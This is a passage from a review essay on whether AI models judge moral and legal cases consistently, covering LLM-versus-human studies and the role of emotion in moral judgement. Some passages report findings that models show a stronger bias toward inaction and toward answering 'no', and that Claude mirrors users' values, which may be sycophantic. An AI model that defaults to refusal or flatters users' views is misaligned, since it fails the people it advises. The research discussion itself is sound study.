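The details of the experiments mostly count against the flattering reading. A judge who excuses Ana for the hospital visit can give that reason openly. But the war-crimes judges didn't mention the defendant's character, so, as with favouritism towards a niece, nobody could challenge its influence or claim the same treatment.

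A judge's sympathy for one party can also affect people who have nothing to do with the case. The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, describes experiments in which judges ruled on whether a jail could strip-search every new inmate. They were more likely to find the policy unconstitutional when the challenger was a student arrested at a protest than when it was a man arrested for a violent crime, although they knew the ruling would apply to all inmates, including violent suspects.

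Mercy doesn't explain the judges' errors in the car-accident case either. Lutzi (2023), in *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought*, reports Klerman and Spamann's own summary that the judges did not favour the more sympathetic party, though they leaned somewhat towards plaintiffs whichever test they had to use. Judges who were supposed to apply the flexible standard tended to apply the old rule about the place of the accident instead, so they erred by being too rigid, or perhaps from habit.

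In the judges' favor, the war-crimes precedent was deliberately weak, so a good judge might have given it little weight, and GPT-4o's strong response to it might have been a mistake. The experiments lack a case in which following the rule would be plainly unjust. If judges departed from the rule in such a case and followed it elsewhere, that would be good evidence that they know when to make exceptions.

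### Law or justice, but not both

Katz and Zamir (2026) come closer to such a test in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*. In six experiments that produced about 50,000 decisions, they compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with lay people and legal professionals, including judges. The cases put a legal rule in conflict with a just outcome. As an illustration, suppose a lease lets a tenant renew until 1 March, and he applies on 2 March because he was in hospital.

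People weigh law and justice against each other, but the models did not. When the researchers told the models to follow the law, they largely ignored justice in both their decisions and their reasoning, and when told to decide by what was just, they disregarded the legal rule.

So "formalist" does not quite describe these models, because a model given a different instruction will ignore the rule just as thoroughly. GPT-4o may have looked formalist in the war-crimes appeal partly because it was asked to act as a judge and had learned in training what judges are officially supposed to do. This dependence on instructions limits how far a machine can be relied on to treat like cases alike. Given the same prompt, a model would treat the tenant in hospital the same way every time. But whether he kept his home would depend on a sentence in that prompt, and two courts with different prompts would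 treat him in opposite ways.

Katz and Zamir had a little more success than Posner and Saran in making the models less formalist. Asking the models to consider sympathy for the parties, or to predict what a judge would decide, helped somewhat, though they remained far more rigid than people. Having to give reasons barely affected them, and neither did precedents. The result for precedents is hard to reconcile with the war-crimes appeal, where GPT-4o followed a weak one. Perhaps precedents affect a model's decision mainly when the rule itself leaves the answer open.

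The same rigidity appears outside court. People sometimes waive their rights under a contract, or even share a loss, when the other side falls on hard times. *AI and the Law* describes experiments in which GPT-4o almost never shared a loss this way and treated strict enforcement as both morally and legally right. Because people were free to be generous and nobody had asked for a legal ruling, the official account of how judges decide is a less convincing explanation for the rigidity here.

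### Less noise than a group of people

Katz and Zamir also found far less noise in the models' decisions than in people's, and other direct comparisons had similar results. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* compared versions of GPT, Gemini and Claude with 123 retired judges on two invented cases, one of rape and one of violence. The models' sentences varied significantly less than the judges'. In NYU Shanghai's *Large Language Models as Jurors*, which used sexual assault cases, models showed less random variation than human jurors and had a higher threshold for finding a defendant guilty.

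If each of the 123 judges gives one sentence, the spread of those sentences includes lasting differences in how harsh the judges are. When one model gives many sentences, their spread corresponds to a single judge's occasion noise. Comparing the two is sensible for a government that wants to replace many judges with one machine, but it shows little about whether the machine is steadier than one conscientious judge would be.

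The results also don't show that the models' sentences were right. The study of retired judges measured accuracy against the judges' average sentence, so if all 123 were too lenient towards rapists, an equally lenient model would score as perfectly accurate. The jury experiment suggests that models can share such errors, since they showed the same psychological biases as human jurors while varying less.

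Models are also inconsistent on some legal tasks. Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) found in *Not ready for the bench* that models' interpretations of legal text were unstable and did not align with people's.

The law often requires people to act "reasonably" without giving a number. A shop must clean up a spill within a reasonable time, for example, but no statute sets a limit in minutes. Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026), in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, surveyed 500 people and tested 26 models on 25 such quantities, including how many hours' notice a landlord should give before entering a flat and how long a police traffic stop should last. About half the people estimated the reasonable amount, and the rest estimated the ideal amount. Each model estimated the reasonable amount 20 times.

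The models' answers mostly fell within the range of people's answers, which is impressive for such vague questions. But the models' answers varied less, and the models occasionally treated a variable standard as a fixed rule. A model that answered "24 hours" to the landlord question all 20 times would be an example. This is not necessarily a fault, because the question mentioned no circumstances that a model could adjust its answer to. A better test would ask about a burst pipe and then about repainting the kitchen, to see whether the number of hours changed.

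The models' leanings are more worrying than their uniformity. Their answers tended to favour companies and the government more than people's did, and to be closest to those of white, male, older and more educated respondents. Patel and colleagues call these findings suggestive and want more research to confirm them. If the findings hold up, a jury of twelve models would have much less of the disagreement that leads human jurors to question one another's assumptions.

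### Doing nothing and saying no

Models can be consistent in moral dilemmas in a way that people would not endorse. In *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) gave 22 realistic dilemmas to a representative sample of 285 Americans and to versions of GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude 3. The models gave more altruistic answers than people when a dilemma set a person's own interest against the greater good. When a dilemma set costs and benefits against a moral rule, the models showed a stronger omission bias, which is a preference for harm caused by doing nothing over harm caused by acting. For example, a parent with this bias might refuse a vaccine because its rare side effects bother them more than the greater danger of the disease.

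A second study, with 490 people, replicated this and found another bias. Every model except GPT-4o tended to say "no", a tendency people did not show. The wording of the question therefore affected what these models recommended, even though the action was the same. Suppose a nurse could move a scarce drug from one patient to save five others. A model with this bias might say "no" when asked whether she should move it, and "no" again when asked whether she should leave it where it is.

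Answering "no" to both questions is inconsistent under any moral theory, because the nurse must either move the drug or leave it, but whether omission bias is an error depends on one's ethics. A utilitarian thinks it is, since five deaths are worse than one however they happen, but many people believe that killing is worse than letting die. *OMIT the Action* (2026) proposes a measure of omission bias that allows for this disagreement and does not depend on how the question is framed.

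Even someone who accepts the distinction between killing and letting die should be uneasy about a model that gives it more weight than people do. A popular chatbot that always advised caution could affect millions of decisions, whereas a friend who did the same would affect only a few.

### When one letter changes the meaning

Most tests of invariance change the wording of a case and check that the verdict stays the same. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) instead changed the wording as little as possible while changing the meaning a great deal, so a good judge's verdict should have changed.

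Schröder and colleagues began with an earlier result that had impressed many psychologists. Across 464 moral scenarios, ratings from the model GPT-3.5 had correlated at 0.95 with people's. They suspected that the scenarios were too close to the model's training data, so they took 30 of them and wrote an altered version of each, sometimes by replacing a single letter. The average ratings below are from people and from GPT-4o-mini, a small model. Negative ratings mean the act was judged immoral, and positive ratings mean it was judged moral.

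| What Person X did | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Cut off an elder's beard to shame him | −2.94 | −3.90 |
| Cut off an elder's beard to shave him | 0.48 | −3.82 |
| Closed the lift door on an elderly neighbour | −2.36 | −3.47 |
| Closed the lift door on an elderly mosquito | 1.22 | −3.28 |
| Paid off debts before buying things for themselves | 2.56 | 3.70 |
| Paid off debts before buying food for their children | −0.32 | 3.81 |

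The model rated the shave as almost as wrong as the humiliation. Its ratings of the shave also varied much less than people's, with a standard deviation of 0.17 compared with 2.26. A researcher who measured only consistency would have preferred the model, even though it had misjudged the shave.

The model's ratings did respond to some changes. In one scenario Person X broke the hand of a wounded fighter to get information, and in its twin he took the fighter's hand instead. The model's rating rose by 1.35 points, a little more than people's did. Perhaps the words "broke" and "took" themselves differ enough to affect the rating. Larger and newer models might well respond to the razor too. But Schröder and colleagues tested other models, including Centaur, which its developers had fine-tuned on about 10 million responses from psychology experiments, and still found notable discrepancies with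 people's ratings. The models also differed greatly from one another on the new scenarios.

People's ratings can mislead too. Some people may have disapproved of the mosquito story because they misread it, and those who rated it near zero may have found it puzzling. But their ratings at least depended on what happened in the story.

### Who gets the kidney

When two options seem equally good, judges and doctors may want to leave the choice to chance. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) tested whether language models would do the same, by giving several prominent models the choices that people had faced about which of two patients should receive a donated kidney. The models' priorities differed starkly from people's. People were sometimes undecided, but the models rarely were, even when they could choose to flip a coin.

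This decisiveness makes a model look consistent, but it can turn a slight preference into an absolute one. Suppose 60% of people would give a kidney to the younger of two patients and 40% to the one who has waited longer. A model that always picked the more popular option would give the kidney to the younger patient every time, which almost nobody had asked for. Fine-tuning on a small number of human decisions often brought the models closer to people, both in whom they chose and in how often they were undecided.

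A newer study, *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026), complicates the claim that models avoid choosing at random. It asked 19 configurations of language models who should get a kidney: a patient who had harmed their own health, one who had not, or either at random. People tended to favour the patient who had not, though about a third preferred a random choice. Most of the models did not base the choice on past behaviour. They rated the unfairness of doing so at 5.6 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.9 for people. Exceptions included Llama-4-Scout, which almost always chose the patient with the healthier past and never chose at random.

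The models and the people gave similar answers about whether patients are responsible for unhealthy behaviour and for the disease it leads to: both said they are. Their answers differed on whether someone should be denied a kidney for this reason, and many doctors would agree with the models' answers.

The two kidney studies are compatible if we distinguish indecision from a belief that a lottery is fair. One person may flip a coin because they can't decide between two patients. Another may be certain that past behaviour is irrelevant and that only an equal chance is fair, and would choose the lottery every time without feeling undecided. The models in the newer study look more like the second person, so choosing at random does not by itself show that a model recognises a close call.

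If a case could go either way, Posner said in his lecture, "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it." A model can choose at random as well as a person can, but a defendant who loses that way may want to confront a person who had the authority to decide and could have chosen otherwise.

### When researchers know the answer

Most of these comparisons don't show whether people or models were right. *Generative Gap Filling* (Arbel and Hoffman, 2026) uses a legal task with a checkable answer. Arbel and Hoffman took real contracts, hid a term that the parties had negotiated, described a situation in which it would matter, and asked readers to predict the term. Judges do something similar when a contract fails to cover something that has gone wrong.

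| Readers | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Chance | about 25% |
| Lay people | about 50% |
| Practising lawyers | 59% |
| Language models | 88% |

The models' predictions depended partly on the particular contract. When Arbel and Hoffman rewrote other terms in a deal, the predictions shifted in the direction the new terms implied, and when they withheld the contract, accuracy fell. They estimate that about two-thirds of the models' success came from general knowledge of how deals work and one-third from the wording of the particular contract. Differently trained models repeatedly gave the same answer, and this time the shared answer was usually correct.

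Accuracy depended heavily on how ordinary the hidden term was. The models were nearly perfect when the parties had agreed to something commercially normal, but right only about 60% of the time when the parties had wanted something unusual. Every group of people did worse than that, so people struggle with unusual cases too. Still, a judge who relied on a model would be most likely to go wrong when the parties had deliberately departed from standard practice.

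The case for replacing human judgement with models is strongest for questions like this one, or like which state's law governs a car accident, where a text or a rule largely settles the answer and someone can check it. The case is much weaker when someone must weigh a tenant's illness against a deadline, or one patient's need against another's. Those answers can't be checked against a text, and models are often consistent because they give one consideration all the weight.

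## Observed use of AI in moral and legal decisions, and what users think of it

Researchers chose the cases in all of these experiments, but people who use chatbots bring their own problems and seldom ask for a verdict in a fixed format. The companies that run the chatbots can study those conversations.

### Values in real conversations

*Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus et al., 2025) randomly sampled 700,000 conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week of February 2025. A small Claude model sorted them by how much subjective judgement they required. Naming the capital of France requires none, while whether someone should leave a tech job in the city for a rural homestead depends entirely on who is asking. The researchers kept the 308,210 conversations (44%) classified as subjective.

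A larger Claude model then listed the values in each conversation. It counted any consideration that seemed to guide Claude's response, even an unstated one. For example, if Claude advised someone unhappy in their role at work to reshape it, the label might be "personal agency". To protect users' privacy, the model counted a user's values only if the user had stated them.

The model found 3,307 different values in Claude's responses, many of which have little to do with morality. The most common were helpfulness (in 23.4% of conversations), professionalism (22.9%) and transparency (17.4%). The method also counts a wide range of conversations as subjective, including one of the paper's worked examples, in which a user wants a shorter product title for an artificial pudding cake. That example comes from a public collection of chatbot conversations.

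The model also classified how Claude responded to the user's values. The last column below leaves out conversations in which it found no values to respond to:

| Claude's response | All subjective conversations | Those with user values |
|---|---|---|
| Strong support | 28.2% | 44% |
| Mild support | 14.5% | 23% |
| Neutral acknowledgement | 9.6% | 15% |
| Reframing (offering another perspective) | 6.6% | 10% |
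| Mild resistance | 2.4% | 4% |
| Strong resistance | 3.0% | 5% |

Most of Claude's strong resistance was to requests that probably broke Anthropic's rules, such as requests for hacking techniques. Users who spoke of "creative freedom" were unusually likely to get strong support, and also unusually likely to get strong resistance. The researchers suggest that the response depended on context, since the phrase could come from someone planning a more fulfilling career or from someone who wants violent content.

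Claude often repeated the user's values, which Huang and colleagues call mirroring. In a second sample, Claude and the user expressed the same value in 20.1% of the conversations where Claude supported a user who had expressed a value, 15.3% of those where it reframed the user's values, and 1.2% of those where it strongly resisted. The last figure is low almost by definition, because "strong resistance" meant that Claude refused or promoted opposing values.

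Mirroring users' values could lead Claude to treat them unevenly. If it mirrors both Ana's love of spontaneity and her brother's loyalty to family, it will judge the same quarrel by two standards. Giubilini and Savulescu's advisor would too, but its users would at least have set it up that way.

But much mirroring is harmless. The values that most often appeared in both the user's and the AI's messages were authenticity, clarity and professionalism, and a user who asks for a clear letter should get one. Huang and colleagues leave open whether mirroring is appropriate or sycophantic, and their data can't settle the question because they didn't compare users who brought the same problem from opposite sides.

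Anthropic also used its own model, Claude, to identify the values Claude expressed. The researchers acknowledge that Claude may be predisposed to find helpfulness because it was trained to value it. Human reviewers agreed with 98.8% of the value labels they checked, and the study reported some unflattering values, such as "dominance" and "amorality", which were rare and may have come from attempts to get around Claude's safeguards. Anthropic published the list of values and their frequencies, but outsiders would need the conversations themselves to check the labels.

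### Judges and arbitrators

Some judges have begun to consult chatbots. In *United States v. Deleon* (2024), the American appeals judge Kevin Newsom considered whether a robber who points a gun at a cashier has "physically restrained" the cashier. He asked three chatbots what the phrase ordinarily means, ten times each, and found that their answers varied in wording but mostly agreed in substance. This was an informal test of whether chatbots define a phrase consistently, not whether they reach consistent verdicts.

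AI has come closer to deciding cases in arbitration, where the parties agree to have a private decision-maker settle their dispute. In late 2025 the American Arbitration Association introduced an AI arbitrator for construction disputes that can be settled from documents alone. The AI drafts an award, and a human arbitrator reviews it. Because arbitration is usually private, outsiders will find it hard to check whether builders with similar claims get similar awards.

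The best evidence on AI in working courts comes from Pakistan. In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) describe a randomised trial of JudgeGPT, a chatbot they built with the country's judiciary. When a judge asks a question, the software searches about 129,000 court opinions and statutes, adds the ten most relevant passages to the question, and sends both to a model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family. The answer cites the passages so the judge can check them.

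The trial covered 1,559 trial judges, about half of those in the country. Of these, 1,197 were randomly assigned to get JudgeGPT and a course on how to use it, 180 to get JudgeGPT and a general course on technology and law, and 182 to get only the general course. Judges who took the JudgeGPT course sent the tool about 212 prompts each, compared with about 25 from judges who had the tool but took the general course.

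Court records list case totals by district, not by judge, so the researchers compared districts with larger and smaller shares of judges who had taken the specific course early on. In the median district, about 20% of judges had taken it early on, and the district closed roughly 1,848 more cases a year than it would have if none had. That increase equals 6.3% of the average district's total.

This effect is surprisingly large given how little the trained judges used AI. If the other judges worked as before, each trained judge must have closed about 30% more cases. Yet trained judges averaged only about five prompts a week, while the average judge in the trial decided 115 cases a month. The increase remained in the researchers' statistical checks, but they have only one year of records from after the training began, and the true effect may be smaller.

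The extra speed doesn't seem to have made the rulings worse. Appeals per 1,000 closed cases fell by less than 1%, too little to be sure they fell at all. A language model picked the better of two opinions by the same judge, one written before the training and one after. It chose the later opinion more often for trained judges than for the control group. Two Pakistani lawyers who checked a sample agreed with the model about 71% of the time, nearly as often as they agreed with each other.

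Judges mostly used JudgeGPT as an assistant. In nearly 60% of prompts, they asked it to explain law or procedure, and in about a fifth, they had already reached a conclusion and wanted help with the text. But in another fifth, they handed over more of the judging, for example by asking which decision was right or having the chatbot supply the reasoning.

None of the trial's main results concern consistency. The researchers counted closed cases and appeals, assessed the writing, and found that the language of opinions had not become more biased on gender or religion. They didn't test whether similar defendants got similar verdicts. Appeals don't measure this either, because a defendant who gets a harsh sentence usually doesn't know what another judge would have given. JudgeGPT might make judges' decisions more consistent by showing them the same precedents, or less consistent if its answers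 depend on how each judge words the question. Mehmood and colleagues could find out by giving the same case file to many judges, as Partridge and Eldridge did in New York, and comparing how much their decisions vary with and without the tool.

### Can people tell who wrote the advice?

Other researchers have asked ordinary readers what they think of a machine's moral judgements. In a moral Turing test, named after Alan Turing's proposed test of machine intelligence, people read moral judgements and guess whether a person or a machine wrote them. In a comparative version, they say which judgement is better.

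In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni and colleagues (2024) showed American adults ten pairs of passages explaining why an act was or wasn't wrong, one by a person and one by GPT-4. Readers first rated the passages without knowing that a computer had written any of them, and then tried to identify the computer's. According to PsyPost's *AI-generated moral advice seen as superior to human answers, study finds*, readers rated the AI's passages as more virtuous, trustworthy and intelligent, and identified them about 80% of the time.

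Garcia, Qian and Palminteri, one of whom works at Google DeepMind, used much older models from the GPT-3.5 family in *A moral Turing test* (2026). Thirty people and two models answered 60 dilemmas and justified their answers. Another 153 people guessed whether a person or a model had written each answer, with a small bonus for every correct guess. They were right 64% of the time when the answers came from people or the earlier model, and 71% when they came from people or the later one.

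In dilemmas like whether to push a man off the footbridge, readers agreed more with the models' answers than with people's, though the difference was clear only for the later model. But they agreed less with answers they believed a machine had written, whether or not it had.

That pattern may have arisen because readers marked down answers they thought came from a machine, or because they disliked an answer and concluded that a machine had written it. Readers tended to disagree with answers that weighed costs and benefits, and Garcia and colleagues suggest that readers may have expected such reasoning from an AI. If so, they were wrong, because the models in this study were no more utilitarian than the people.

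### Trust in machine advisors

Researchers can separate these explanations by giving people the same advice and changing only its stated source. Myers and Everett, at the University of Kent, did this in the first of four studies with 2,604 people in total. They gave readers advice on sacrificial dilemmas and told some that it came from a human expert and others that it came from an AI. The AI label alone made readers trust the adviser less. They were also less willing to rely on it for other issues and would blame someone more for following its advice.

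People who agreed with the AI's advice still expected to disagree with it more often in future than with a human advisor. Myers and Everett think that people see good advice from an AI as more likely to be a fluke than good advice from a human. Many potential users, then, don't believe that machines judge more consistently than people, whether or not they do.

Distrust might fade once people see what a chatbot can do. Several studies have used "The Ethicist", a *New York Times* column in which the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah answers readers' moral questions. The Decoder reports that in one of them, Dillion and colleagues had 900 people rate advice from Appiah and from GPT-4o on 50 dilemmas. Participants rated GPT-4o's advice as more morally correct, trustworthy, thoughtful and accurate than Appiah's, while the ratings for nuance did not differ significantly.

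Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, point out that GPT-4o may have seen some of those columns in training. Their own study avoids this problem because it used 20 dilemmas that the newspaper published after GPT-4, the model they used, was released. They also gave the model one of Appiah's replies to imitate, so that style would matter less.

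In a pilot study, readers who didn't know the source of the advice preferred the model's in 57% of choices. A panel of academics and clergy preferred it in 55.5%, but the panel was too small to rule out an even split.

Their main experiment divided 642 people into three groups:

| What people saw | Chose the human |
|---|---|
| The dilemma only | 72.6% |
| Both pieces of advice, with their sources | 53.2% |
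| Both pieces of advice, without their sources | 46.3% |

The researchers conclude that distrust shrinks when people experience the quality of the advice. That is plausible, but part of the first drop may be due to a change in the question. People who saw only the dilemma said whom they would prefer to get advice from, while the others said which piece of advice was more useful. Someone could reasonably find a chatbot's answer more useful and still want to talk to a person. Each person was also in only one group, so the study didn't track changes in anyone's attitude. The last two groups are easier to compare because they answered the same question about the same advice. Naming the sources moved about 7% of choices towards the human.

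### What readers' approval can show

These studies asked readers how good the advice was, and a high rating is not evidence that the model would give the same advice again. Suppose a chatbot tells Ana's brother on Monday to forgive her and on Thursday to insist on an apology, and argues well for both. If one group of readers rates Monday's advice 6 out of 7 and another group gives Thursday's advice the same rating, the chatbot scores well even though it contradicted itself. To detect this, researchers would have to collect several answers to each dilemma and compare them.

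A high rating is also not evidence that the advice is correct. Dillion's readers gave their opinion when they called GPT-4o's advice "more morally correct", and the researchers had no answer key to check it against. Readers tend to trust advice that matches what they already think, so a sycophantic model would score well on trust. In Myers and Everett's first study, prior agreement predicted trust much more strongly than whether the advisor was human.

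Penn Today's *Would you trust AI for ethical advice?* reports that Appiah attributed the Wharton result to the model's persuasiveness and to its having found a "cultural average". Advice near the average will please many readers whether the average is right or wrong. Someone who thinks that morality is whatever the community teaches might count closeness to the average as a kind of correctness. But the ratings would still measure this poorly, because they mix approval of the verdict with approval of the prose. *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* describes evidence from healthcare that people are more willing to follow an artificial agent's ethical advice when the agent seems intelligent, and that its voice can convey intelligence.

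The ratings are good evidence of how readily people would accept a machine's advice, which matters to a hospital or court considering one. People were more likely to prefer the chatbot's advice when they didn't know where it came from, so an organisation that wanted them to follow it would have a reason not to say that it came from a chatbot.

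## Whether moral judgement needs feeling: arguments and studies of patients

People who doubt that a machine could judge Ana often give the reason that it has no feelings. That objection could mean at least four things:

- Emotion causes moral judgements. Ana's neighbours condemn her because the thought of her brother alone with the sofa makes them angry.
- Moral judgements consist in emotion. The neighbours' anger, or their readiness to feel it, is the condemnation.
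- People need emotion to learn how to judge. Someone who had never minded another person's disappointment could not have found out what is wrong with breaking a promise.
- People need emotion to answer for their judgements. A judge who cannot feel remorse cannot take responsibility for condemning Ana unfairly.

Psychologists can test the first three on people whose emotions are unusual because of brain damage or psychopathy. The fourth is about what people owe each other, and we can learn much less about it from studying patients.

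### Four arguments for feeling

David Hume gave the classic argument that emotion causes moral judgements. Moral judgements move people to act. For example, someone who thinks it would be wrong to let her brother down by not turning up is at least somewhat motivated to go. Reasoning alone doesn't move people to act, because it only tells them what is true and how to get what they already want. So moral judgements cannot come from reasoning alone. The weak point is the premise that moral judgements move people to act, since some people seem to know that an act is wrong and not care.

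The psychologist Jonathan Haidt tested Hume's view experimentally. He and his colleagues told people about a brother and sister who sleep together once, use two kinds of contraception, keep it secret and are glad they did it. Most people said at once that this was wrong. When an interviewer pointed out that the story ruled out each harm they mentioned, many gave up their reasons but still said it was wrong. Haidt concluded that a quick feeling usually produces the verdict and that reasoning comes afterwards to defend it. Edward Royzman and his colleagues later found that many people didn't believe the siblings would come to no harm, so they did have a reason for their verdict.

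Jesse Prinz goes further than Haidt. On his account, to think an act wrong is to have a sentiment against it, a lasting disposition to feel guilt if one does it oneself and anger if somebody else does. Because it is a disposition, a tired judge can condemn Ana without feeling anything at that moment. But something that could never feel guilt or anger could not think she had done wrong, even if it said so. A machine's verdicts could still be useful on Prinz's view. A camera can sort ripe tomatoes from green ones without experiencing red, and a machine might likewise sort wrongs from innocent acts, provided that people's reactions had set the standard.

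The argument about learning comes from the psychologist James Blair. A small child who hits another child sees a crying face, which most children find unpleasant. After enough of these episodes, the thought of hitting becomes unpleasant too, and the child comes to regard hitting as bad whether or not an adult is watching. A child who isn't bothered by crying would never form this association. She could still learn that adults forbid hitting, but only as a rule like the one against running in the corridor.

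The argument about answering for one's judgements comes mainly from P. F. Strawson's 1962 lecture *Freedom and Resentment*. Strawson observed that if someone treads on my hand, it may hurt just as much whether he did it by accident or out of contempt, but I will resent only the contempt. He called resentment, gratitude and forgiveness reactive attitudes, and thought that holding people responsible largely means being prone to feel them. These attitudes make sense only towards someone who could have shown us good will, though we can manage, repair or avoid anything else.

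### The Kantian reply

Kant thought that moral judgement came from reason. In the *Groundwork* he imagines a man who used to help others out of sympathy, until his own grief left him unable to feel any. If the man now makes himself help someone because it is his duty, Kant says, his action has real moral worth for the first time. When he acted from sympathy, he did the right thing by luck, since sympathy might equally have moved him to help a thief with a heavy sack.

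Kant gave one feeling, respect for the moral law, a role in moral judgement, but he thought reason produced it. The philosopher Jeanette Kennett has used the example of autism to defend a similar view. Many autistic people find it hard to read other people's feelings, yet are conscientious about fairness and use reasoning to work out what they owe others. If empathy were the source of moral concern, this combination should be rare.

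A Kantian can reject all the arguments that moral judgement needs feeling and still deny that a language model makes moral judgements. In Kant's view, moral agents must recognise for themselves what morality demands and impose it on themselves. A program that applies a rule because a developer trained it to do so has not done this, even if the rule is correct.

### Whether empathy makes people unfair

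Emotion might also make moral judgement worse. The psychologist Daniel Batson and his colleagues tested this in 1995 with an interview about Sheri, a ten-year-old girl with a terminal illness. She was on a charity's waiting list for a treatment that would make her remaining years more comfortable. The researchers asked some people to listen objectively and others to imagine how Sheri felt. Everyone could then move her up the list, ahead of children with a stronger claim. Of those who had imagined her feelings, 73% moved her up, compared with 33% of those who had listened objectively.

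Sheri's claim to the treatment was the same in both groups, and nobody had heard an interview with the children who lost their places. Empathy therefore made people worse at treating like cases alike, much as sympathy for a defendant seems to have swayed the judges in the war-crimes appeal.

Paul Bloom built a general argument on results like this in his book *Against Empathy* (2016). By empathy he means feeling what another person feels. He compares it to a spotlight, because it picks out one person at a time and people tend to point it at those who are near, attractive or like themselves. It also doesn't grow in proportion to the number of people affected, since nobody feels a thousand times worse about a thousand deaths than about one. Bloom recommends caring about people's welfare without sharing their pain, which he calls compassion, and combining it with reasoning about harms and benefits.

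This doesn't count against most sentimentalists. Compassion is an emotion, and Prinz himself thinks that empathy is a poor foundation for morality and that anger and guilt matter more. Hume knew that sympathy favours people close to us, and he thought we correct for this by judging character from a general point of view that others can share. In a companion experiment, Batson's team found that people who had favoured the person they felt for still agreed with everyone else that favouring someone was less fair, so empathy had changed their behaviour more than their moral judgements.

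A machine that felt nothing for Sheri would presumably leave her where she was on the list. But somebody had to decide that the children in greater need should come first, and it is hard to see why anyone would draw up such a list without caring about sick children.

### Adults with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex

Adults who suffer damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the middle of the front of the brain, usually keep their intelligence and their knowledge of social rules but feel less compassion, shame and guilt. Their moral judgements should change if emotion causes such judgements, but stay normal if emotion only follows them.

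Koenigs, Young and colleagues (2007) tested six such patients in *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements*. All six had abnormally weak sweating responses to upsetting pictures. A clinician, drawing on interviews and family members' reports, rated five of them as having severely reduced empathy, embarrassment and guilt. The researchers compared the six with 12 people who had damage elsewhere in the brain and 12 healthy people. Everyone read 50 scenarios and said whether they would do what each one proposed.

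| Kind of scenario | Number | How the six patients answered |
|---|---|---|
| No moral question | 18 | Much like the others |
| Moral, with harm at a distance, such as diverting a runaway boxcar | 11 | Much like the others |
| Moral, with harm by one's own hands, where nearly everyone agrees, such as abandoning a baby to avoid the work of caring for it | 8 | All refused, like the others |
| Moral, with harm by one's own hands, where people disagree, such as smothering a baby to save several people | 13 | More willing to do the harm |

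In the last group of scenarios, the patients' odds of agreeing to the harm were 4.7 times those of the healthy people. If a healthy person had a 30% chance of agreeing to smother the baby, a patient would have about a 67% chance. The patients were more willing than the healthy people in all 13 scenarios. But there were only six patients, so the true difference could be much larger or smaller, and the comparison only just reached the usual threshold for statistical significance.

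The patients answered eight scenarios normally, although healthy volunteers had rated these as upsetting as the 13 that the patients answered differently. So people with badly weakened social emotions still rejected some very upsetting acts. Koenigs and colleagues suggest that they were relying on rules they knew explicitly. "Don't harm people" and "save as many as you can" both forbid abandoning a baby for convenience, so rules are enough in that case. When the two rules conflict, most people feel a strong aversion to the harm, which decides the answer for many of them. The patients lacked this aversion. Antonio Damasio, one of the researchers, told Science News in *Feeling Right from Wrong* that people's judgements can be the result of "reason alone, of emotion alone, or of a mixture".

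Later results are mostly similar. *Reduced empathic concern leads to utilitarian moral judgments in trait alexithymia* lists about ten studies of patients with this kind of damage, frontal lobe injuries, or a form of dementia that affects the frontal lobes. All these groups were more willing than other people to sacrifice one person to save several. The paper attributes this to reduced empathy for the victim. A patient who would smother the baby may therefore give the utilitarian answer without caring more than anyone else about the people she would save.

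Skin responses support the idea that patients with ventromedial damage judge differently because they lack an emotional response. According to the review *Practical Implications of Empirically Studying Moral Decision-Making*, healthy people with stronger skin responses to such dilemmas are less inclined to endorse the harm, and these patients endorse it without showing the response first. Damage to the hippocampus, a region best known for its role in memory, can shift verdicts the other way. In *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making*, McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016) found that patients with this damage approved of sacrificing one person less often than healthy people did and had stronger skin responses.

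Experiments with money complicate this account. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. Patients with ventromedial damage refuse unfair offers more often than other people, although refusing costs them money. *The role of social cognition in decision making* concludes that a simple explanation based on altered emotional responses is inadequate, since the same patients seem too unemotional in one task and too emotional in the other. Koenigs and colleagues reply that the damage blunts concern for others but leaves people quick to anger when someone provokes them personally. That fits what families report, but it also means that everyone in the dilemma experiment had some emotions, though the patients' differed from other people's. The dilemmas were also hypothetical, so we don't know what the patients would do if they faced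 one in real life.

It is also unclear whether this part of the brain produces emotion. Hu and Jiang (2014), in *An emotion regulation role of ventromedial prefrontal cortex in moral judgment*, describe its precise function as unsettled and propose that it helps to regulate emotions. *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Damage*, a review of studies of these patients, reports that they also tend to judge by outcomes and neglect intentions. For example, they are likely to be too lenient towards a man who puts what he thinks is poison in a colleague's coffee if it turns out to be sugar. Neglecting intentions is not obviously an emotional failure.

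The studies of patients moderately support the claim that emotion causes some moral judgements, mainly those about cases where serious considerations conflict and someone must do the harm by hand. They count against the claim that emotion causes all moral judgements. They are harder to use against Prinz, who could say that the patients keep some of their old emotional dispositions, or that when they say "that would be wrong" they are now only reporting what they used to think.

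### Damage in early childhood

Patients who suffered the damage as adults had already spent decades learning from their emotions. To find out whether people need emotion to learn morality, we need patients whose damage occurred before they could learn much.

Such people are very rare. Neurologists in Iowa described two in 1999. A vehicle had run over one when she was 15 months old, and surgeons had removed a tumour from the other's brain when he was three months old. Both had normal intelligence and grew up in stable homes with attentive, college-educated parents. Their brothers and sisters turned out well. The girl stole, lied constantly and attacked people, and from the age of three, punishment made little difference to her. The boy seemed only mildly difficult at first, but as a young man he stole, ran up debts and threatened people. Their families and doctors saw no sign of guilt in either.

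As adults, these two patients also reasoned about moral dilemmas differently from people with later damage. People injured as adults can usually explain social rules even when they don't follow them. These two approached a dilemma mostly by asking how to avoid punishment, as a child of about ten might, and they seem never to have acquired that knowledge of social rules.

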